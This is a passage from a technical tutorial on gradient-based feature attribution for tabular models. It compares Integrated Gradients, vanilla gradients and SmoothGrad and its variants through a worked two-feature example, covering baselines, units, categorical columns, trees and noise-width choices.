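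Integrated Gradients handles this case because its path starts before the flat part. On the way from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), feature 1's derivative falls from 1.6 to 0.0005 and averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 0.5 gives 0.25, the entire change in the output, from 0.5 to 0.75. Feature 2 has a derivative of 0.199 all along the path but scores zero because its value equals its baseline. Gradient times input multiplies feature 1's value by the slope at the end of the path, so its total of 0.0003 misses nearly all of the change.

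The model uses feature 2 despite its zero attribution. Lowering feature 2 from 0 to −0.25 reduces the output by 0.049, while lowering feature 1 by the same amount reduces it by only 0.011. Feature 1 has the larger effect for decreases of more than about 0.37. Lowering it by 1 reduces the output by 0.5, compared with 0.171 for feature 2. The vanilla gradient suits someone worried about small measurement errors because it measures sensitivity. Integrated Gradients measures contribution relative to a baseline, which is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

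A different baseline changes the contributions. From (−1, −1), Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.171. From (1, −1), it gives 0 and 0.171. The zero is correct for that comparison, because feature 1's term is equally saturated at 0.5 and 1, so the output doesn't differ between them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts such zeros as a failure of Integrated Gradients in flat regions, since the feature does affect the output nearby, but the fault lies in choosing a baseline that doesn't fit the question.

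Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. Tabular data rarely has such a baseline. After standardisation, a row of zeros represents a person with the average value in every column, and the model may give that person any score. In the running example, it gives 0.5.

The integral also needs a numerical approximation. The 2017 formula samples the gradient at the far end of each step. With 20 steps it gives feature 1 a score of 0.230 in the running example, which is 8% too low, and with 300 steps it gives 0.249. Sampling at the middle of each step gives 0.250 with four steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking completeness and using more steps if the scores don't add up to the change in the output.

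Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how well attributions track contributions in trained networks. They simulated tables in which the outcome is the sum of a separate effect for each feature, plus noise, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test rows. With numeric features, the correlations for vanilla gradients varied widely around zero, whereas Integrated Gradients with the feature means as its baseline did well. The gradient result follows partly from the definitions, because if a feature contributes 2x, a perfect gradient is 2 in every row, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The result is therefore good evidence against reading gradients as contributions, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate as slopes.

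### Gradients carry units

A derivative is the change in the score per unit of the feature, so it depends on the unit. Suppose feature 2 of the running example is income, with a mean of £40,000 and a standard deviation of £15,000. If the network takes income in pounds and standardises it in the first layer, every prediction stays the same, but the derivative shrinks from 0.199 per standard deviation to 0.0000133 per pound. Feature 1's gradient, which was 370 times smaller than feature 2's, is now 40 times larger. The choice of unit doesn't affect shuffling, which only moves values already in the column.

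Multiplying the gradient by the input cancels the units, but the result still depends on where the zero point is. For an applicant with an average income, the standardised value is 0 and so is the product. In pounds, the product is 40,000 × 0.0000133 = 0.53, which is more than the 0.5 that feature 2's term can add. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer in either unit as long as the analyst converts the baseline too. Leaving the baseline at zero when income is in pounds compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, and raises feature 2's score from 0 to 0.248.

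Standardising the columns is a convention, and it can also mislead. For example, two yes-or-no columns might each add 0.1 to the score when the answer is yes. If the answer is yes in half the rows for one column and 1% for the other, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1. After standardisation, the gradient for the rare answer is a fifth of the gradient for the common one, although either answer changes a prediction by the same amount. This may suit a global ranking, where a rare answer affects few rows, but it understates the answer's effect for an applicant who gave it.

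### Columns with nothing between the values

The derivative with respect to a categorical or count column describes rows that cannot occur. For example, a region column has no value halfway between Scotland and Wales, and a count of defaulted loans cannot increase by 0.01. The training data don't constrain this derivative, because training only adjusts the model's outputs at the values that appear in the table.

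Suppose a column contains only 0 and 1, and a model's output depends on it as follows:

f(x) = 0.2x + kx(1 − x)

The last term is zero at both 0 and 1, so the model predicts 0 and 0.2 there whatever k is, and data containing only these two values cannot determine k. The slope is 0.2 + k at 0 and 0.2 − k at 1. With k = 1, the gradient at 1 is −0.8, which suggests that having the attribute lowers the score, when it raises it by 0.2. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 gives 0.2 for every k, because completeness makes the attribution equal to the difference between the predictions at the two endpoints.

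Koenen and Wright found strong negative correlations between gradients and true effects for binary features in trained networks. They suspect the cause is unusual interpolation or extrapolation around 0 and 1. A curve that rises steeply from 0 and flattens or falls before 1 would have that effect.

One-hot encoding adds another problem because a feature's columns always sum to 1. If a network adds a constant to a separate weight for each region's column, raising the constant by 5 and lowering every region's weight by 5 leaves all predictions on real rows unchanged but lowers every region's gradient by 5. The starting weights and other details of training determine which version a network learns.

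Majdandzic, Koo and colleagues analysed this problem in 2023 for networks that read DNA, where each position is a one-hot choice among four letters. Their correction subtracts the average gradient over the categories from each category's gradient:

corrected Gᶜ = Gᶜ − ¼ Σ_d G_d

where the sum runs over the four letters. For a column with m categories, the factor is 1/m. Gradients of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for three regions become 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and so do gradients of 5.3, 5.1 and 4.9. The subtraction removes the arbitrary part that all the categories share.

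The correction takes little work, but it can't determine the slope for a category that never occurs in the training data. It also doesn't fix the curvature that the term kx(1 − x) produces between real categories, since this curvature changes the differences between gradients as well as their average.

Replacing categories with integers removes the redundant columns but creates a false order. A derivative for a region coded 3 describes a step towards the region coded 4. Some foundation models encode categories this way internally. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), TabPFN v2 first converts categories to numbers and normalises all the features. A gradient taken after that step therefore describes movement between arbitrary codes in normalised units.

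Changing the category and comparing the two predictions is more reliable. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend starting from the row's actual category, so that only one of the two rows is artificial. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and every row it uses contains a real category. The changed row may still combine values implausibly, such as a Scottish region with a Welsh postcode.

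### Trees have no slope to measure

A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero for almost every row and undefined at a threshold. Suppose a tree replaces feature 1's smooth curve in the running example with a jump from 0 to 0.5 at x₁ = 0. Feature 1's permutation importance is then 0.125, slightly more than before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at x₁ = 0. Integrated Gradients also fails on this tree. The output rises by 0.5 between (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), but the gradient is zero wherever it is defined along the path, so feature 1's score is zero.

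Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extended the method for this reason in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. They worked at ZestFinance, which built credit models, and a lender might combine boosted trees with a neural network in such a model. Their version also assigns credit to features at the jumps, so the scores again add up to the change in the output. In the example above, it would give all 0.5 to feature 1.

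Scholbeck and colleagues suggest abandoning derivatives for all non-linear models, including smooth ones. They prefer a forward difference, f(x + h) − f(x), which changes only one feature by a chosen step h. This gives the exact change in the prediction, and a large enough step will often cross a tree's threshold. The step also makes the unit explicit. A step of one kilogram is the same as a step of 1,000 grams, whereas the derivatives per kilogram and per gram differ by a factor of 1,000.

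The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the step size h. One standard deviation is often suggested, but large steps can move points outside the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a single feature between −5 and 5. With a step of 1, the differences became erratic for values above 4, where the second prediction lies outside the training range. Shuffling has the same extrapolation problem, but here the analyst can reduce it by taking smaller steps.

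### Probability or logit

In a binary classifier with one logit, the gradients of the probability and the logit differ only by the factor p(1 − p). With several classes the difference is more serious. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a class probability from the gradients of the logits. Their result is equivalent to

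∂p_c/∂x = p_c Σₖ pₖ (∂z_c/∂x − ∂zₖ/∂x)

where z_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability. Only differences between logits matter. If one feature raises all three logits of a three-class model by 2 per unit, its gradient is 2 for the logit of class 1 and zero for the probability. If another feature raises only the logit of class 1, by 0.5 per unit, and that class has a probability of 0.6, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.12. The logit gradient ranks the first feature higher, although changing it slightly would not affect any prediction.

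Adding the same function of the inputs to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observed. Training therefore does not prevent two networks with identical probabilities for every row from producing contradictory explanations.

The gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the model is confident, which is the argument for using logits instead. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for Integrated Gradients, whose path usually includes less confident points, but accept that logits may work better for methods that use only the gradient at the input. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, describes the choice as still under debate and notes that most methods use logits. For a table with several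 classes, the difference between two classes' logits avoids both problems. Anything added to every logit cancels, and the gradient doesn't shrink just because the model is confident.

A classifier's output does not always determine the decision by itself. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves a fixed percentage of applications, so each decision depends on how the applicant ranks against the others. An explanation of the raw score may therefore not explain a refusal. They convert scores to ranks with a smooth curve and assign credit to the input features for the change in rank.

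### From single rows to a global ranking

Averaging the local gradients over a dataset gives a global ranking of features, but positive and negative slopes can cancel. If the score depends on x² and x is symmetric around zero, the average derivative is zero no matter how strong the effect is. The usual solution is to average the absolute values, E|∂f/∂xⱼ|, as *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains.

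In the running example, the mean absolute gradients are 0.198 for feature 1 and 0.141 for feature 2, which ranks the features in the same order as permutation importance. But feature 2 has the larger gradient in about 78% of rows, as it does at the input (0.5, 0). Feature 1 has the larger mean because its gradients are very large near the switch, where the 20% of rows between −0.25 and 0.25 supply 96% of its total. Ranking the features within each row and then averaging the ranks would put feature 2 first.

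This concentration also makes the average noisy. With 100 rows, the standard error is 0.043 for feature 1 and 0.006 for feature 2, so the sample would rank them in the wrong order roughly one time in ten. A steeper switch makes the problem worse. If the 8 in the formula were 800, the mean absolute gradient would still be 0.199, but about two rows in a thousand would contribute nearly all of it. A tree with a jump at the same place makes almost identical predictions but has a mean absolute gradient of zero.

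Squaring the gradients before averaging puts even more weight on steep places. It gives 0.224 and 0.023, a ratio of almost ten, compared with 1.4 for the absolute values and 2.7 for permutation importance. The squared version has a mathematical advantage, however. When the features are independent standard normal variables, the model outputs the true probability and the loss is squared error,

PIⱼ ≤ 2 · E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)²]

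For feature 2 the bound is 0.046, close to the actual score of 0.042. For feature 1 it is 0.448, four times the actual score of 0.111. A small mean squared gradient therefore guarantees a small permutation importance, but the importance can also be small when the gradient is large. Kucherenko and Iooss draw the same conclusion for a related measure, the share of the output's variance that involves a feature. They add that the two rankings can be very different for highly non-linear models.

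Even without squaring, a small, rapid oscillation in the model's output can make the rankings disagree. Suppose the output includes the term 0.05 sin(50x₃). This term changes the output by at most 0.05 in either direction, and its permutation importance would be only 0.0025, but its mean absolute gradient is 1.59, eight times that of feature 1.

Gradients can separate the features a model uses from those it doesn't well. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether the ten largest absolute gradients in each row belonged to those ten. The separation was nearly perfect for linear effects and for categorical features, and very good for non-linear effects even with little training data. Their features were independent and didn't interact, which makes the task easier than on most real tables.

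## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies

The vanilla gradient gives the model's slope at a single point, and that slope can change a lot over a short distance. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model. In the running example, SmoothGrad ranks feature 1 above feature 2, reversing the vanilla gradient's ranking.

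### Unsteady gradients in an image network

The method comes from work on image classifiers. A gradient map shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel as brightness, and these maps tend to have many bright pixels scattered outside the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for the cause by moving one image in small steps towards a noisy copy of itself. The added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the sequence correctly. But the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably relative to the largest derivative in the image.

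Many networks behave this way because they use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps at every border between two pieces. Ordinary training fits the network's outputs but doesn't limit how much the gradient changes from one piece to the next.

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that these jumps cause the speckle and have little meaning for the classification. They also considered that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, and accepted that averaging might sharpen the maps for some other reason. Their published plot follows a single pixel, so it shows that such jumps occur but not how common they are. It also shows nothing about networks trained on tables, which usually have far fewer inputs.

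### The procedure and the original advice

To explain one input x, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose a noise width σ and a number of copies n.
2. For each copy, draw one random number per feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to x.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

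As a formula, the score of feature i is

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)

where εₖ is the noise in copy k. The model stays as it is, and the only extra cost is n backward passes in place of one. With 50 copies, it needs as many gradients as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. The same averaging also works on top of other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, and on a small network for handwritten digits. For the photographs, they recommended a noise width of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Less noise left the maps speckled and more noise blurred the object, but the best width varied between images. Averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more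 coherent than those from vanilla gradients or Integrated Gradients.

They judged all of this by eye, because nobody knows the true importance of a pixel. In a photograph of a gazelle, a map whose bright pixels cover the animal looks right to a person, but the network may have relied on the grass. Even this check is impossible for a row of a table, because no outline shows which of 30 columns should score highly. The recommended settings therefore have no direct justification for tabular data.

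### The gradient of a smoothed model

The smoothed model is the function obtained by averaging the model's output over Gaussian noise around each input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

With an unlimited number of copies, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of this function:

∂f_σ/∂xᵢ(x) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε)]

This is because the slope of an average equals the average of the slopes. If two curves rise by 1 and 3 per unit, their average rises by 2. Sarpong and Commey give the condition that the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, which ordinary networks easily satisfy.

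SmoothGrad is therefore the vanilla gradient of a different function, and it has the same properties as any vanilla gradient. A feature that doesn't affect the model's output gets a score of zero. In a linear model, every copy has the same gradient, so the noise doesn't change the scores. A feature's score still depends on the feature's units. The scores are still slopes, so they don't add up to a prediction.

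For the running example, f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂), the smoothed model has an exact formula. Φ(kx) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below kx. After adding noise to x, it becomes the probability that Z falls below kx + kε, or equivalently that Z − kε falls below kx. Z − kε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + k²σ², so

E[Φ(k(x + ε))] = Φ(kx/√(1 + k²σ²))

Smoothing a normal curve gives another normal curve with a gentler slope. With σ = 0.5, the steps are:

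- For feature 1, k = 8 and √(1 + 64 × 0.25) = √17 = 4.123, so 8 becomes 8/4.123 = 1.940.
- For feature 2, k = 1 and √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, so 1 becomes 0.894.
- The smoothed model is f_σ(x) = 0.5Φ(1.940x₁) + 0.5Φ(0.894x₂).
- At (0.5, 0), its derivative for feature 1 is 0.5 × 1.940 × φ(0.970) = 0.242.
- Its derivative for feature 2 is 0.5 × 0.894 × φ(0) = 0.178.

The vanilla gradients at this input were 0.0005 for feature 1 and 0.199 for feature 2. SmoothGrad changes feature 2's score little but raises feature 1's almost 500-fold, making it the larger of the two. Feature 1's steep switch lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and about 24% of the noisy copies fall there, where the gradient reaches 1.6. The other copies mostly fall on the flat parts and contribute almost nothing.

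This reversal occurs because SmoothGrad averages gradients over a wider neighbourhood, in which feature 1 matters more. It does not come from removing meaningless fluctuations, since both curves in the running example are smooth and 0.0005 is the correct slope at (0.5, 0). SmoothGrad also describes a model with different predictions. The original model gives this input a probability of 0.75, and the smoothed model gives it 0.667. Whether the averaged gradient is more useful than the slope at the point depends on the noise width and the purpose of the explanation.

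Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found a related effect on photographs when they compared an ordinary image network with a robust one, trained to ignore small changes in the pixels. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps came to resemble the robust network's vanilla gradients, with a similarity score up to about 1.4 times the original. They warn that this could mislead users by making two different classifiers look alike. The identity makes the resemblance less surprising, because SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the ordinary network, which, like the robust network, responds weakly to small pixel noise.

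### Where the identity fails

The identity requires a continuous model. The earlier tree is not continuous, because it has a jump at x₁ = 0 in place of feature 1's curve. Smoothing the jump gives the curve 0.5Φ(x₁/σ). For σ = 0.5, the slope of this curve at x₁ = 0.5 is 0.242, the same as before to three decimal places. But the tree's gradient is zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives zero however many copies the analyst draws.

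*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) derives a second formula for SmoothGrad, the covariance between a feature's noisy values and the model's output, divided by σ². The proof uses a version of Stein's lemma that requires derivatives to exist only almost everywhere. This condition is too weak, because the tree meets it but has a SmoothGrad score of zero, while the covariance formula gives 0.242. The two formulas agree for continuous networks, including those with ReLUs. The covariance can be computed from predictions alone, so it can measure the slope of a smoothed tree. It also links SmoothGrad to LIME.

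### Absolute, squared and variance versions

Several calculations are called SmoothGrad. The formula above keeps the sign of each gradient, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. Sarpong and Commey define the method as the average of the absolute gradients, and *BayesGrad* (2018), which uses networks for molecules and other graphs, also takes the size of each gradient before averaging. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. They found signs informative for digits, which are always white on black.

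Taking the absolute value after averaging gives the size of the smoothed model's gradient, but doing so before averaging breaks the identity, and the result is generally not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Two other versions change the average itself. SmoothGrad-Squared is the mean of the squared gradients. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant that was nevertheless the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who studied permutation importance with Mentch.) VarGrad is the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced it and credited the idea to Jaime Smith. *Noise-adding Methods of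 Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes it as

VarGrad = mean of the squared gradients − (mean gradient)²

so it equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of ordinary SmoothGrad.

The signed and absolute versions give the same scores on the running example, because both of its curves always rise. Adding a third feature with the small ripple from the previous section, 0.05 sin(50x₃), shows the difference. The table gives the scores at (0.5, 0, 0) with σ = 0.5 and unlimited copies.

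| Version | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.0005 | 0.199 | 2.5 |
| Signed SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.178 | 0 |
| Absolute SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.178 | 1.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.273 | 0.032 | 3.13 |
| VarGrad | 0.215 | 0.0007 | 3.13 |

The ripple is the kind of fluctuation Smilkov and colleagues had in mind. Signed averaging removes it completely because the upward and downward slopes cancel. It remains in the other three averages, where it ranks far above the features that control the prediction. An analyst who wants to remove small, rapid fluctuations therefore has to keep the gradients' signs when averaging.

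VarGrad also changes the ranking for a different reason. Feature 2 has a steady slope, and a steady slope has almost no variance, so feature 1's score is more than 300 times as large. In a linear model, VarGrad is zero for every feature, including the most important one. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Seo and colleagues proved that VarGrad is independent of the gradient itself and reflects higher-order derivatives. For a small noise width, it is approximately

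VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

which measures how quickly feature i's slope changes as any of the features changes. This is useful for finding unstable slopes, but it's a poor measure of importance on tables, where many relationships are close to linear.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gave similar maps on image networks, because the mean gradient was often much smaller than the typical size of a single gradient. Both methods also did far better than the signed average in their retraining tests. On tabular data, the two can differ. For feature 2, SmoothGrad-Squared is about 50 times VarGrad.

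### How many copies a ranking needs

The scores above assume unlimited copies. With a finite number, SmoothGrad is a sample average and has sampling error. For feature 1, the gradient varies widely between noisy copies. It is below 0.01 in about 62% of copies, because they land on a flat part of the curve, and can be as high as 1.6 in the others. Its standard deviation is 0.46, almost twice its mean of 0.242. For feature 2, the standard deviation is only 0.026.

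The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 50 copies, feature 1's standard error is 0.46/√50 = 0.066, slightly more than the gap of 0.063 between the two features. About one run in six ranks feature 2 first, even with the same model and input. With 500 copies, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the wrong order appears in only about one run in a thousand. With five copies, there's a 9% chance that every copy misses the switch, which leaves feature 1 with a score below 0.01.

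Enough copies for an image may therefore be too few to rank the columns of a table. Neighbouring pixels form a shape that a viewer can recognise even when each value is imprecise. A table row has no such redundancy, and a ranking can depend on the difference between two individual scores. Even in images, Bansal and colleagues found that maps from 50 and 800 copies looked stable but differed in the values of individual pixels. These differences were more than five times as large for the ordinary network as for the robust one.

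Steep models need more copies. If the 8 in the running example were 800, feature 1's smoothed gradient would still be 0.242, but the region where the output switches would be much narrower. Very few copies would land in it, and the gradient there reaches 160. Matching the precision that 500 copies give in the original example would take more than 60,000. No number of copies is enough for a tree, because its output changes in jumps.

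Agarwal and colleagues prove a general bound. Let G be the largest size of the gradient, d the number of features, e the acceptable error and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. It is enough to use

n ≥ C · (G/e)² · ln(d/δ)

copies, where C is a constant that they don't specify. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, whereas doubling the number of features adds only a few. Without a value for C, the bound can't give an analyst an actual number.

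In their experiments, they needed far fewer copies than the theory suggested. They trained small networks to predict bankruptcy among Polish companies and purchases by online shoppers. When they compared each row's explanation with those of slightly altered rows, the differences levelled off at about 200 copies. Fewer copies were probably enough because the networks had only two layers of ten units and used ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. They also summed the differences over all features and averaged them over rows, so two columns with similar scores can still swap ranks even when the average difference is small.

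The standard error of a signed SmoothGrad score is approximately √(VarGrad/n), which for feature 1 is √(0.215/50) = 0.066. An analyst can compute the score and its standard error from the same gradients, and keep adding noisy copies until the gap between two features' scores is several times the gap's standard error. If the gap stays small, reporting a tie is more honest than reporting an order that depends on the random seed.

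Averaging over many rows doesn't always remove sampling error. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), a benchmark, turned local scores into global ones by averaging their absolute values over rows, which prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling. With 50 copies, the ripple's signed score has a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.25, so its average absolute value is about 0.20. Over the whole dataset, feature 1 scores 0.177 and feature 2 scores 0.133. The ripple would therefore rank first globally purely because of sampling error, and a larger dataset would not help. With 500 copies, its score falls to about 0.06 and it ranks last.

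### Choosing noise for different columns

Pixels share one scale, so a single noise width suits them all, but the columns of a table have different scales. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is large for a count of children and trivial for an income in pounds. The usual solution is to standardise the columns and use the same noise standard deviation, σ, for all of them, as Agarwal and colleagues did. A σ of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation of each column.

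An analyst can get the same result in the original units by giving each column its own noise width. If income has a standard deviation of £15,000, σ = 0.5 corresponds to a noise width of £7,500. The analyst then has to multiply the gradient per pound by 15,000 to compare it with the other columns. Separate widths are also useful when one column needs a different amount of noise, for example when a blood test has a known measurement error.

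Smilkov and colleagues' rule of setting σ to 10% to 20% of the input range works poorly for tabular data, because a column's range depends on its extreme values. In 1,000 rows of a standard normal column, the range is typically about 6.5, which gives a σ between 0.65 and 1.3. In 100,000 rows it's about 8.8, so the recommended noise would grow by a third just because the table is longer. A single billionaire in an income column would increase the noise much more. The σ of 0.5 in the running example is about 8% of the range in 1,000 rows. *BayesGrad* uses a fixed σ instead of the relative rule, which was more stable in its experiments.

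Software defaults differ widely. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks, uses five copies and a σ of 1.0. Xplique's *SmoothGrad* uses 50 copies and a σ of 0.2, which matches its recommended 20% of the range if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. On standardised columns, however, 0.2 is only about 3% of the range. In the running example, these two noise widths rank the features in opposite orders even with unlimited copies.

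Captum accepts only one σ for each input tensor (a block of numbers passed to the model), so an analyst who wants different noise widths for different columns has to rescale the columns or pass them as separate tensors. Its basic gradient method, Saliency, returns absolute values by default. Anyone who adds noise averaging to it without setting "abs" to False gets an average of absolute gradients, which is not the gradient of the smoothed model.

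### Categorical columns and impossible copies

Gaussian noise makes little sense for a categorical column. A one-hot row for Scotland might become 0.7 Scotland, 0.4 Wales and −0.2 England. The training data contain no such rows, and averaging over them doesn't correct the gradient. In the earlier example of a yes-or-no column with the output 0.2x + x(1 − x), the gradient at x = 1 was −0.8, although having the attribute raises the score. The gradient is linear in x, so averaging it over symmetric noise, as SmoothGrad does, still gives −0.8 for every noise width.

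Agarwal and colleagues avoided the issue by discarding the categorical columns before training, because their theory assumes continuous features. This is acceptable in an experiment about the theory, but an analyst explaining a deployed model can't drop columns the model uses.

A more practical option is to add noise only to the numeric columns and keep the categories at their actual values. In Captum, this means passing the two groups as separate tensors and setting σ to zero for the categorical one. The numeric scores are then gradients of a model smoothed over the numeric columns alone. For a categorical column, the analyst can switch the category in every noisy copy and average the change in the prediction. This gives the effect of the switch on the same partly smoothed model without a derivative between categories. Because the result is a change in the prediction and the numeric scores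 are slopes, the analyst has to report the two separately or multiply each slope by a stated step to make them comparable.

Adding noise to counts and bounded columns can also produce impossible values. Two missed payments might become 2.3, and a count of zero becomes negative in about half the copies. A network may behave oddly at such values, and SmoothGrad gives the gradients there the same weight as any others in the average.

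Adding noise to correlated columns can create unrealistic rows, as shuffling does, but on a smaller scale. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real rows. Independent noise with σ = 0.5 shifts that difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.71, which moves many copies outside the data. Noise with the same correlation as the features reduces the standard deviation of the shift to 0.22. The average is still the gradient of a smoothed model, but the smoothing is now mostly along the direction in which the two features vary together. However, the correlation has to be estimated from data, so the explanation of a fixed model then depends on which rows the analyst used.

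## How the amount of noise changes the explanation

In the running example, the feature that ranks first depends on SmoothGrad's noise width σ. The table gives the exact scores at the input (0.5, 0), assuming unlimited copies. The last two columns multiply each score by σ to convert the slope into the change in output corresponding to a step of one σ.

| σ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 × σ | Feature 2 × σ |
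|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.198 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.178 | 0.121 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.141 | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.198 |

### From one point to the whole curve

With no noise, SmoothGrad is the vanilla gradient. At σ = 0.1, feature 1's score is 18 times larger than without noise. It is still about 20 times smaller than feature 2's, because only 0.6% of the copies reach feature 1's steep switch between −0.25 and 0.25. The two scores cross at σ ≈ 0.30. Feature 1's score peaks at σ ≈ 0.48, where the typical size of the noise matches the input's distance from the centre of the switch. Feature 2's score falls slowly as σ increases, because the input lies on the steepest part of its curve and the noise moves every copy to a less steep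 part.

Beyond the peak, many copies jump over feature 1's switch and land on the flat part on the other side, so its score falls too. When σ is very large, the copies spread so widely that the rising part of either curve is narrow by comparison. The average slope then depends on how far a term rises in total, and hardly at all on how quickly it rises:

score ≈ total rise × φ(0)/σ

Both terms rise by 0.5 in total, so at large σ both scores approach 0.199/σ and the two features tie. If feature 2's term rose by 0.6 instead, it would rank first again.

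A near-tie also takes many copies to resolve. At σ = 2 the gap between the scores is only 0.007, while the gradients of individual copies vary widely. An analyst would need about 8,000 copies to make the gap twice its standard error.

The crossing point at 0.30 applies only to this input. For a row at (0, 0), feature 1 has the larger score at every σ, because the row lies in the middle of the switch. For a row at (1, 0), feature 2 has the larger score at every σ. An analyst therefore can't assume that the σ at which the ranking changes for one row holds for the rest of the table.

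### The size of the change in question

The covariance formula from the previous section implies that, for a continuous model, SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the linear function that best fits the model's outputs on the noisy copies. The noise width σ sets the size of the input changes over which this function is fitted, so the right σ depends on the size of change the analyst is asking about.

Suppose both features are blood tests with a measurement error of 0.1 standard deviations. To study the effect of these errors, an analyst should use σ = 0.1, which shows that a typical error moves the prediction by about 0.001 through feature 1 and 0.020 through feature 2. A doctor might instead want to know which feature's drift over a year matters more. If patients' values drift by about half a standard deviation in that time, the doctor should use σ = 0.5, which ranks feature 1 higher. Both rankings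 are correct, and neither is a less noisy version of the other.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that SmoothGrad gives the linear model whose gradient has the smallest squared error against the network's gradients over the noisy copies of the input. As the noise level σ shrinks, the result approaches the vanilla gradient. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that unless the network itself is linear, any explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood.

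The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof constructs a neighbourhood around a bad point that may be far from any real row. In the running example, however, the bad point is at the centre of the switch, only half a standard deviation from the input. The vanilla gradient for feature 1 is 0.0005, which is exact at the input but wrong by about 1.6 at the centre of the switch.

Even the best linear fit can be poor. Its squared error is the sum of the VarGrad scores, which is 0.215 at σ = 0.5 in the running example. The mean squared gradient is 0.305, so a single slope per feature leaves about 70% of it unexplained. Reporting VarGrad next to SmoothGrad would alert readers to a poor fit with almost no extra computation.

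Sarpong and Commey describe σ as a trade-off between locality and stability. Moving the input from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 0.25 raises feature 1's vanilla gradient about 400-fold, from 0.0005 to 0.216. At σ = 2, the same move changes the feature's score only from 0.096 to 0.099. The explanation at σ = 2 is far more stable because it covers a neighbourhood so wide that moving the input hardly changes it.

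Someone with one specific change in mind can test it directly instead of using SmoothGrad. Lowering feature 1 by 0.5 reduces the output by 0.25, but raising it by 0.5 has almost no effect. Two extra predictions are enough to find this difference, whereas SmoothGrad averages over both directions.

Researchers who work with images still mostly choose σ by looking at the results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sets it between 5% and 20% of the input range, based on sample pictures and Smilkov and colleagues' original advice. It also notes that the speckle the noise removes may or may not reflect real features of the model. For a table, reporting the scores at several noise widths, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1, is safer than picking one, unless a particular size of change is of interest.

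### The higher-order expansion

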